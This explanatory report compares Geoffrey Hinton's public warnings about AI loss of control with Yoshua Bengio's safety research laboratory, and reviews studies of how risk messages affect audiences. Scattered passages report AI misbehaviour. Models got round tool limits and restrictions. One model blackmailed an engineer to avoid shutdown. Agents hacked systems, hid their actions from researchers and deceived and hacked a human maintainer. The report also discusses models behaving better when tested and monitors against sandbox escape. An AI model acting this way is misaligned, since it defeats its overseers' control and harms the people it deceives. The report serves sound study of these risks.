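# Public warning or a research program: two roles for eminent AI scientists who fear AI

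## The two roles and the scientists who took them

Modern AI systems such as ChatGPT run on deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple units that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun received most of the credit for making these networks work. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*.

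Two of the three, Hinton and Bengio, became alarmed around 2023 and now think the technology may escape human control. Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto who also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, left Google in spring 2023 and began warning people. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton, then 77, says his mission is now to tell people about the risks, not to do research ("I'm a bit old for that"). Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and the most-cited computer scientist in the world, kept doing research but changed its subject. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that works on making AI safe.

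In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how he changed his mind about the dangers of AI. He had worked on the principles of intelligence since 1986 and recalls barely thinking about misuse. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control problem and understood the argument, but carried on as before because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him, and by the middle of 2023 he put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read up on AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

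The two men differ, but their roles overlap somewhat. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview that October, reports that Hinton gave GPT a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm, and that it designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results in minutes, work that would once have taken him a week. Bengio also warns a great deal, and his website carries newspaper articles and a speech to the UN Security Council alongside his technical papers. The two differ in where they put most of their effort and in whether an organisation supports their research.

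### What counts as a research program

In this report, public warning means speaking to the public and to governments about a danger through interviews, speeches, testimony and open letters. Hinton's interview with Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, is a clear example. A warning needs a speaker people will listen to and a claim they can understand, but it doesn't need to include a solution.

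A research program is a sustained technical line of work, and showing that someone has one takes more evidence. It needs a stated problem narrow enough that one could tell whether it had been solved, a proposed method, people who work on it, money to pay them, and results that others can check. A founder can supply the first four on the day of the launch. Bengio's launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, described a problem and a method, and Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) reported roughly $30 million in funding. Only results show that the method works, or even that it can fail in an informative way, so they deserve the most weight. A mathematical argument, an experiment or released code would all qualify.

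By this standard, Hinton's afternoon with GPT is research but not a program. The same is true of his suggestion to Zhao that engineers should give future AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. Hinton identifies a problem and roughly describes a solution, but he offers no training method to try. Programs often start from less, but someone else would have to develop the idea into one.

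### Alignment and loss of control

Hinton and Bengio worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. Much of the technical work to prevent this concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Alignment is difficult because developers do not write goals into a neural network. They train it and then look at what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs, describes two ways training can go wrong. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that it was right, but no more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that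 always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

An AI can be misaligned without being out of control. Loss of control begins when measures for stopping the AI no longer work and nobody can restore them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists unintended actions that the company's model, Claude, took on real websites. Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. These are failures of alignment, but the company noticed them, judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and could still intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one way of intervening, a program that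 watches for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

For people to lose control of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three things must combine: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities, and a setting that gives them the access to do harm. When the report appeared in February 2026, it judged that current systems fell well short, partly because they lost track of long tasks. Some of that judgement now looks outdated. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). An incident like this is evidence about the first two conditions, but weaker evidence that people would be unable to recover control afterwards.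 *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published that October, still found only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, though it favoured continued monitoring of the capabilities that could lead to them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts it as loss of control when people passively hand over control, for example by coming to rely on AI for every important decision. Here the term covers only the active kind, in which the system works against the people trying to correct it, because Hinton's warnings and Bengio's laboratory are mostly about that kind.

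### Russell, Sutskever and LeCun

Two other senior scientists took the research route. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. He was worried about AI long before 2023, and founded a research centre there to study how to build machines that stay under human control. Ilya Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student, worked with him on the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and later co-founded OpenAI. He left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only aim is to build superintelligent AI that is safe.

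LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years chief AI scientist at Facebook and its successor Meta, rejects their alarm. His disagreement can't be explained by distance from them, since he did his postdoctoral research under Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, as GeekWire noted at the time of the award. Deferring to the most distinguished expert therefore can't settle the matter, because equally distinguished experts disagree.

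Bengio offers two explanations for this. The first is psychological: researchers, including himself, want to think of their life's work as good, which leads to self-serving and confirmation biases. The second is that caution means different things to a scientist and to a decision-maker. His example is from 1939, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

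The second explanation seems more useful, since Hinton and Bengio have reputations at stake too and could also be accused of bias. It shows how two people could agree on the odds and still behave very differently in public. But it doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because LeCun thinks the odds are far lower than Hinton and Bengio do.

### Pielke's four roles

There is an older vocabulary for what scientists do when their subject becomes political. Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, set it out in his book *The Honest Broker*, and he summarises it in an online series that shares its title with the book's last chapter. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, distinguishes four roles, which he means as ideal types:

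- The pure scientist does research and wants no part in policy. Pielke doubts that this person exists for long in the real world, because funding comes with expectations of relevance.
- The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, usually as a member of an expert committee.
- The issue advocate argues for a particular course of action, and so tries to reduce the choices under consideration, often to one.
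- The honest broker of policy alternatives lays out the available choices, sometimes adds to them, and leaves the decision to others. Pielke's comparison is with a travel website, which lists the flights and doesn't say where to go.

He adds a fifth, disreputable one: the stealth issue advocate, who pushes a policy while pretending only to report the science.

Public warning belongs mostly with issue advocacy. When Hinton argues that companies should have to prove an AI system safe before releasing it, as drug makers must, he is an advocate in Pielke's sense. A bare statement that the danger exists is harder to classify. It resembles a science arbiter's answer because it recommends nothing, but often no decision-maker asked the question and no committee has endorsed the answer. Pielke is suspicious of this middle ground because he thinks experts who call themselves mere communicators, without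 considering which role they are in, tend to slide into stealth advocacy. His remedy is for scientists to be open about their role, and he considers a scientist who openly argues for a policy to be on safer ground than one who presents the same preference as a scientific finding.

Pielke (2007), in the book chapter *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy. But he worries that it crowds out the other roles, above all honest brokering, until science merely lines up behind existing political camps.

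Founding a laboratory fits none of Pielke's four roles well. Its researchers may work like pure scientists, but Bengio started LawZero expressly to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, which is a view about how society should develop AI. The founder is not a science arbiter either, because the laboratory is trying to build something rather than answer a government's question. The honest broker comes closest, because Pielke allows that a broker may invent new choices, and a new kind of AI system would be one if it worked. But a broker is supposed to be indifferent among the options, and a founder has staff, donors and a reputation tied to one of them.

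Pielke insists that his list of roles is complete, and it may well be for his purpose, which was to sort the ways experts bring their knowledge to a decision. A successful laboratory would instead change the options. A legislator who hears only warnings has to choose between slowing AI down and accepting the risk, and a method for building controllable systems would give her a third option. The roles also describe activities more than people. Bengio arbitrates when he chairs an international committee that assesses evidence, advocates when he argues for regulation in newspapers, and also runs a laboratory.

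### Two questions, three audiences

The sensible way to compare how much Hinton's and Bengio's roles add to safety is by counterfactual contribution, meaning what happens when a person takes a role, minus what would have happened had they not taken it. Hinton reasons this way about his own past when he tells Zhao that, without him, AI might have arrived a week or two later. If that is right, his research mattered less than his fame suggests, because others would have done it. Applying the same test to their current roles means asking whether someone else would have been heard if Hinton had not given his warnings, and whether the researchers in Bengio's laboratory would have done similar work elsewhere.

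The other question is how advocacy without research affects a scientist's credibility. This is separate from how much good the scientist does, since a scientist might lose standing among colleagues by campaigning and still do more good than in a laboratory, or keep everyone's respect and achieve very little.

Credibility here means how far an audience takes a speaker to be competent, honest and well-meaning. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) measure it with survey items on competence, integrity and goodwill. These can change independently, so a listener may come to see a campaigning scientist as both kinder and less expert. Credibility also depends on the audience. Van Sebille and colleagues note that scientists who hesitate to speak out fear losing the public's trust, but also fear reprimands from their peers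 and institutions. The study surveyed about a thousand Dutch adults, so its results are relevant only to the first fear.

A warning about AI has at least three audiences. One is the public, most of whom can't judge the technical argument and have to judge the speaker, so a Nobel Prize matters far more to them than a recent publication.

Governments have advisers who can look into the details, and they have to divide limited money among several risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that the US government's AI centre concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity, while South Korea's safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate. An official choosing between these priorities needs more than a trustworthy person's assurance that the danger is serious. The officials who listen to warnings also partly select themselves. Huxiu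 reports that Hinton was slightly more hopeful after a closed briefing for US senators in 2026, but he added that the senators who came were the ones already concerned.

Other researchers are the hardest to impress with a title, since many can check the argument and some have titles of their own. They are also the people who would have to do the technical work, or refuse it if they think it dangerous. In a recent article listed on his website, Yoshua Bengio urges employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. His readers at those companies probably know the systems better than he does, because they work on them, and they can reasonably ask whether he has somewhere better for them to go.

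## What Geoffrey Hinton has done since leaving Google

### A retirement with a date attached

Hinton told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75, his age when he left Google. He said he chose the timing so that he could speak freely to a New York Times reporter on 1 May 2023. His account differs from the usual story that he quit in protest, or at least to warn the world. CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* has a headline to that effect.

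He said this two and a half years after the event, and people tend to remember events as neater than they were, but the reporting from that week is consistent with his account. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown covered a conference where Hinton spoke two days after the Times article appeared, and gave Hinton's age as part of the reason he left. The other part was that he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. At the conference, Hinton said he didn't think Google had done anything wrong. He later told Zhao that the company had behaved fairly responsibly in holding back chatbots that already worked, though partly to protect its search business.

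Hinton was late in his career when he left Google, and would probably have retired if he hadn't begun warning people about AI. His warnings therefore probably took little time away from research.

He has described his purpose in much the same way ever since. In The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), a transcript of his interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, he calls warning people his "main mission". Speaking to Zhao six months later, he contrasted this with his earlier mission, to understand how the brain learns. He thinks he "sort of failed at that", and that modern AI was a side effect of the attempt. He no longer takes students.

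Besides his age, Hinton points to the small chance that any one researcher will find the next big idea. Perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on his ideas when he was developing them, but hundreds of thousands are looking now. That is an argument against more research on making AI smarter, and Hinton doesn't extend it to safety. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he asks young researchers to compare the number of people improving AI with the number trying to keep it under control, and then to consider where they would make the most difference. By that reasoning, a famous newcomer to safety research could add a lot. The only reason Hinton gives for not doing safety research himself is that he is too old.

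### The argument he repeats

Hinton's case for worrying about loss of control has kept the same outline since 2023:

1. Digital systems can pool what they learn, so they can come to know far more than any person.
2. A system that pursues goals will find that gaining control helps with nearly all of them.
3. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, so people shouldn't count on staying in charge.

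Hinton changed his mind because copies of an AI model can pool what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between its units, which are just numbers. People's brains also work by connection strengths, but nobody can copy them, so people have to pass on what they know in sentences. Hinton gave Bartlett a rough model of this process, in which the listener's brain adjusts its connections to make the speaker's next word less surprising. The listener learns almost nothing from the last word of "fish and chips", but much more from the last word of "fish and cucumber", because it is more surprising. Talking is a slow way to convey a subject like quantum mechanics. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, all have the same connection strengths, so whatever one copy learns can go straight to the rest. A model can also outlast its hardware, because another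 machine can run the same numbers.

This part rests on technical knowledge, and few people know the subject better than Hinton. But copies of a chatbot mostly don't change their connection strengths while they talk to users. The pooling happens when developers train the model. It also shows only that a machine could know much more than a person, which is no reason by itself to think the machine would take over.

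Hinton's argument depends on the claim that AI systems will seek control. In 2023, according to Brown, he worried that someone would eventually give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and noted that systems like ChatGPT already had it. By the time he spoke to Zhao, companies were selling agents, which are AI systems that act in the world, for example by buying things with a user's credit card. An agent has to create subgoals to be useful. If its goal is to get to America, it first has to get to an airport. Whatever its goal, an agent can't achieve it after someone has switched it off, so staying in existence is also a subgoal, and so is getting more control.

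AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and they were discussing it long before Hinton was. He readily admits he was slow, and told Bartlett that other people saw the danger of smarter-than-human AI 20 years ago. The argument is partly technical and partly armchair reasoning. Useful agents do form subgoals. Whether they will seek control depends on how far ahead they plan and whether seizing control is easier than cooperating with the people who have it, and expertise in training neural networks doesn't settle either question.

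Experiments help more, and Hinton increasingly cites them. One of his favourites is a test in which a model learned that an engineer might turn it off, read emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair, and resorted to blackmail. Hinton calls this spontaneous. Nobody told the model to do it, but the testers supplied both the threat and the means, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but is weak evidence of how often one would. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence. According to Hinton's account in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), the agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, and worked out for themselves how to collaborate and how to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

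In the same report, Hinton gives a more careful version of an old thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and so can't have meant for it to kill them. Intelligence might therefore fix misunderstanding, but Hinton worries about a system that understands what people want and has other priorities. He also thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people to get things done.

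The claim that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent is an analogy. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a recent version that compares people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult. The comparison is flawed because developers have means of control over an AI that a child doesn't have over an adult. They build it, choose what it learns from, and can copy it, run it through thousands of tests and look at its internal workings.

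Hinton's replies to this are better than the analogy. He told Zhao that an off switch won't help because an AI much smarter than the person guarding the switch would talk that person out of using it, perhaps by explaining that the electricity would fail and people would starve. On testing, Huxiu reports his concern that training by reward may teach a system how to pass an evaluation, so that it behaves better when tested than when deployed. Researchers can check both claims by measuring how persuasive a model is and by comparing how it behaves when its input suggests that someone is watching with how it behaves otherwise.

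None of this yields a probability, and Hinton told Bartlett that the 10 to 20% he often gives for extinction is "just gut".

### The Nobel lecture and the banquet speech

Hinton expected his 2024 Nobel Prize to help him warn people about AI. "It will make people take me more seriously," he says in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows*. At the ceremonies in Stockholm, he warned about AI in his banquet speech but not in his Nobel lecture.

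The lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), which he gave on 8 December, contains no warning at all. It explains the work that won him the prize. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that are either on or off, joined in pairs by connections of varying strength. Some units hold an image, and the rest, the hidden units, are supposed to work out what is in it. In 1983 Hinton and Terry Sejnowski found a remarkably simple rule for learning the connection strengths. While the network is "awake" and looking at real images, each connection gets a little stronger whenever the two units it joins are both on. While the network is "asleep" and generating images of its own, the same connection gets a little weaker whenever both are on. Over many images this comes to:

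change in strength = small constant × (how often both units are on when awake − how often both are on when asleep)

When the two frequencies match for every connection, the rule stops changing anything. The aim is for the patterns the network generates on its own to resemble its training data.

The method was far too slow for large networks. Seventeen years later, Hinton realised that removing the connections between hidden units made it fast enough to use. From 2006, his laboratory, along with Bengio's and LeCun's, used stacks of these simpler machines to pretrain deep networks. Researchers soon found other ways to do that. Hinton compares the machines to enzymes because they helped persuade the field to believe in deep networks, after which nobody needed them.

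Two days later, Hinton gave his *Banquet speech* (2024), a few minutes long and mostly about the dangers of AI. He lists near-term risks, including surveillance by authoritarian governments, phishing, new viruses, and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He then says we have no idea whether we can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than people, and that companies chasing short-term profits won't put safety first. He calls for urgent research on how to prevent such beings "from wanting to take control".

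The word "wanting" matters there because Hinton doesn't expect anyone to make a superintelligence that is unable to take over, so he thinks researchers should work on what it wants. His later proposal about mothers starts from the same premise.

### What he asks for

In May 2023 Hinton told the conference that he wished he had a simple solution to push but didn't, and that people should get together and think hard about the problem. When he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he still said he had no recipe. But City AM's *British ‘godfather of AI’ awarded Nobel prize* also reports a specific request, that governments force the big companies to spend far more of their "resources" on safety research. He cited OpenAI as an example of a company that might otherwise give that research low priority. He named no figure, though at an AI company "resources" would have to include computing power as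 well as staff.

Since then the list has grown:

- AI systems should need safety approval before release, as new drugs do. Hinton told the Atlantic, in the interview Ma reports, that this comparison went down well with the US senators he briefed in September 2026.
- Governments should have independent evaluators to test the models, because a company shouldn't be the judge of its own product.
- Regulation should work like a steering wheel more than a brake. Companies could still get rich, but only by doing things that are good for people. Huxiu adds that he sees taxes and incentives as part of this.
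- Countries should cooperate on how to stop AI from wanting to take over, even if they compete on everything else. None of them wants to lose control to a machine, so he thinks their interests line up on this one question.

His warnings have also become more urgent. After the September briefing he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. In October he spoke of one or two years, and Huxiu explains that he meant the time left to prepare, not the time until disaster. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Guardian interview that month in which he gave people "a couple of years" to adapt. On the day the interview ran, he also signed an open letter calling for an international body on AI containment. By November, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, he thought proper regulation might have to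 wait for a serious incident.

Hinton's position on slowing AI development is less clear. In 2023 he thought stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, given the competition between companies and between countries. He told Bartlett in 2025 that AI was too good for too many things to be stopped. Kennedy, who interviewed him for Channel 4 News in November 2026, puts him firmly among those who urgently want to slow it down. These views are compatible, since he could want slower development without expecting it to stop. Huxiu reports that he gave an A to Anthropic head Dario Amodei's plan for pacing frontier development, and an A+ to Amodei's courage in proposing it. But he told the Atlantic that the labs' support for slowing down, while better than nothing, is not enough without outside evaluators.

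Hinton's recent interviews go well beyond AI. Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, reports that he warned of a fascist drift in Silicon Valley and said that a Trump victory in the midterm elections would end American democracy. In the Guardian he attacked Trump personally. In Pielke's terms, this is issue advocacy on several issues, and a listener who disagrees with Hinton about Trump may be less willing to listen to him about AI.

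### The "maternal instincts" proposal

Until 2025, Hinton could describe a bad future with superintelligent AI but not a good one. The good future he then thought of was based on a baby and its mother, the only example he could find of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one.

He told Zhao that this works because evolution made the mother unable to bear the sound of the baby crying, gave her hormones that reward her for looking after it, and made her care about it. He argued that people should therefore stop thinking of future AI as a brilliant assistant that takes orders, which he says is how technology bosses think of it, and build something that cares more about people than about itself. Such an AI might be able to rewrite its own code to stop caring, but it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instincts. If one AI mother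 went rogue, the others would keep her under control.

Hinton doesn't say how to train this instinct, how to measure it, or what result would show that the idea is wrong, and a research agenda would need all three. On training, he says that "we figure out how to build in very strong maternal instincts", which states the problem without giving a method. The closest equivalent in machine learning to a mother's hormonal rewards would be rewarding a system for treating people well. Developers already do something like this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field reports that Hinton considers RLHF a temporary fix, so Hinton would need a method that works better, which he doesn't describe.

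Measuring whether an AI system cares about people is difficult because of a problem with evaluations that already worries Hinton. A system that had learned to look caring would give the same answers on most tests as one that cared.

Hinton's claim that a caring AI would refuse to edit out its own caring is the one an experiment could most plausibly refute. Researchers could give a model the chance to do so and see what happens. But a refusal would be ambiguous, because any system that pursues a goal has a reason to protect it, whether or not the goal is good. If developers got the maternal instinct slightly wrong, the refusal to change that Hinton is counting on would also make the AI resist correction.

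There are other difficulties, and several come from things Hinton says elsewhere:

- He is dismissive of "aligning" AI with human values, because people's values conflict. Asking for it, he told Zhao, is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles. An AI mother would have billions of children who disagree about what is good for them, so she'd have the same problem.
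- His safeguard against a rogue mother needs the other mothers to be sound. But if they are copies of one model, then by his own argument about pooling they share everything, including the flaw. Mothers that different companies had trained separately would be a better safeguard.
- A baby controls its mother only in the sense that it gets looked after. It can't overrule her. So life under a superintelligent mother would itself be a loss of control, though perhaps a pleasant one. Hinton more or less accepts this, and says that the leaders of technology companies won't like it.

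Hinton told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months, that other people had thought about it before him, and that he hadn't read all the literature. He also suggested that each country could have a research institute with access to that country's smartest AI. The institutes would test techniques for making an AI not want to take over, and tell each other which ones worked without revealing how their own AI was built.

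This is the most practical part of the proposal. It assumes, as Hinton says, that making an AI benevolent is more or less independent of making it smart. RLHF is a reason to doubt this, since it made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful. A government might not want to give a rival a technique like that. Still, such an institute could test many ideas besides Hinton's.

In late 2026 he still held the basic view. He told the Atlantic that people might be safer with a more intelligent AI if its main concern were their well-being, and he told Kennedy that far too little effort was going into working out how to "share the planet" with a superintelligence. Huxiu reports that his forthcoming book, *Smarter Than Us*, is about whether people can make such systems care about them.

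### His publications and his technical ideas

Hinton gives a lot of interviews, but his name is also on papers about AI safety, so the interviews alone don't settle whether he has a technical safety agenda. In 2024 he co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* with Bengio and many others. The paper combined priorities for technical research with proposals for governance.

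In September 2026 he joined 21 others, including Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, on a paper about AI systems that do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if AI took over the work of building its successors. The central calculation, as 董 describes it in the Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, extra research effort produces AI researchers good enough to add even more effort, and progress accelerates. Central estimates of *r*, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

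That calculation depends on large assumptions. According to Huxiu, the paper describes its evidence as preliminary and lists possible bottlenecks, including computing power, data and training time. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, lists the remedies that governments would carry out: companies would report how far they have automated their research, regulators would keep inspectors inside the companies, and development could be cut back or paused if a company failed to meet safety standards.

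The paper is serious work, and more precise than anything one can say in an interview. It forecasts a danger and proposes rules, but doesn't offer a way to make an AI system controllable. It's also unclear from the list of 22 authors how much of the thinking was Hinton's.

The research Hinton has been doing himself, with GPT's help, has no obvious bearing on who controls AI. In 2026 he went back to a 30-year-old idea, the wake-sleep algorithm, as part of his lifelong work on how the brain learns. The algorithm shares a theme with his Nobel lecture, which he ended by saying he was still optimistic that the brain learns by using sleep to unlearn things.

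Hinton describes his most testable safety idea in a few sentences of the interviews. He thinks developers should choose training data much more carefully. Companies train language models on nearly all the text they can find, which, he told Zhao, will include things like the diaries of serial killers. He wouldn't teach a child to read from those, or let a child see them before the child had a strong moral sense. Huxiu reports his suggestion that developers might train a model mostly on examples of good behaviour first and add examples of bad behaviour later.

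Unlike the maternal proposal, this idea includes a specific step to take in training. Researchers could train two models on the same text in different orders and compare how often each deceives or harms people in tests. If the order made no difference, that would be evidence against this version of the idea. Hinton thinks better data would help but not solve the whole problem, and he cites no experiment of his own. With a small team and a year's funding, the idea could become a modest research program. For now, he has ideas about technical safety and has put his name to other people's research agendas, but he doesn't have one of his own.

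### The Hinton Lectures

Hinton also shares his platform with people who work on the technical problem themselves. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke first, followed by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the main developers of RLHF.

According to Field, Hinton told the audience that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He also said of RLHF that getting a system to produce answers people like is different from making sure it pursues the goals they intended.

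Christiano gave an example from earlier in the year. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, in order to complete a challenge. A human maintainer stood in its way. The agent tried to hide what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. This illustrates Hinton's argument about subgoals much better than the example of the five-year-old and the adult. Deceiving the maintainer was a means of finishing the task, so nobody had to give the agent a wish for power.

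Christiano then said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. The technical guest was therefore also giving a public warning, with a shorter timeline than most of Hinton's. He had the advantage of having helped build the training method he was criticising, so he could explain from experience how a model comes to produce high-scoring outputs instead of helping anyone.

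## How a scientist's warning reaches the public, governments and new researchers

Lectures like the ones Hinton and Christiano gave in Toronto don't make AI any safer by themselves. Other people have to act on them, and that takes several steps:

1. A speaker whom people find credible gives the warning.
2. Journalists report it.
3. Some of the audience change their minds about the danger.
4. Some of those people do something about it. Voters and legislators press for rules, or researchers change what they work on.
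5. The pressure leads to a law or public money, or the researchers produce something that works.

A warning can fail at any of the four steps between the speech and a law or a useful piece of research. If each step succeeded half the time, one warning in sixteen would get that far. Nobody knows the real odds, and a famous speaker gets many tries, but because a warning can fail after it reaches the press, headlines are weak evidence of an effect on laws. Scientists can also bypass the press by briefing a senator in private.

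### News coverage

Hinton gets into the news more easily than almost any other scientist. In the week he announced he had left Google, he said requests to talk were coming in every two minutes (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). He expected to share his views with Musk, the White House and the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders. A few days later, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) listed interviews with the BBC, CNN, Reuters and Wired, and noted that the rapper Snoop Dogg was citing Hinton's view that AI is "not safe".

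In November 2026 Hinton spoke to European leaders in Dublin, and two newspapers gave his warning very different headlines. The Irish Examiner's headline, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026), continues with the condition "if artificial intelligence cannot be controlled". The headline in the Danish tabloid B.T., *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), translates in full as "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Hinton usually puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, and a month earlier he had told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything specific, as Constantin reports. Danes who saw only the headline may hold the forecast against Hinton if it proves false in 2029.

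Another complaint is that reporters don't explain where the ideas come from. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls Time's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and argues that coverage should mention the two communities that shape the debate about AI risk. These are the rationalists, who try to reason more clearly and have long written about AI online, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The complaint applies less to Hinton than to most people who give these warnings because he came from mainstream neural network research, which is probably one reason journalists like to quote him.

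### What risk messages do to people's beliefs

A common objection to warnings like Hinton's is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does through bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, ran the best experiments on this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

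Three online survey experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news items about existential risk from AI, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

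The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's length. Both results remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third study they also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after the correction.

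The studies showed no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third study, which was larger, showed no drop, and people in all its conditions thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

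So reading five headlines changes people's opinions a little, at least for the length of a survey. Hoes and Gilardi's result removes one reason to think Hinton's warnings do harm, but it covers only what individuals worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, notes that existential risk could still crowd out other problems inside institutions, where agendas and funding are limited.

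The experiments also varied the story but not the person telling it. Other surveys come closer to testing the messenger. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw a news item. Its *Paper Summary* lists items with different messengers, including Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and the physicist Stephen Hawking. But the items also differ in much else, such as format and script. CNN's item about Hawking is mostly an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat.

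*AI x risk in the news* compares how much items from different news outlets raised awareness. An Economist item had the largest effect, a 52% increase. Items from CNBC and CNN and a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing AI safety writer, each reached 48%, and two Fox News items reached about 30%. The post suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. That is plausible, but each outlet ran a different piece, so the content could also explain the differences. And when a survey questions the same people before and after they see an item, some will guess what answer the researchers want.

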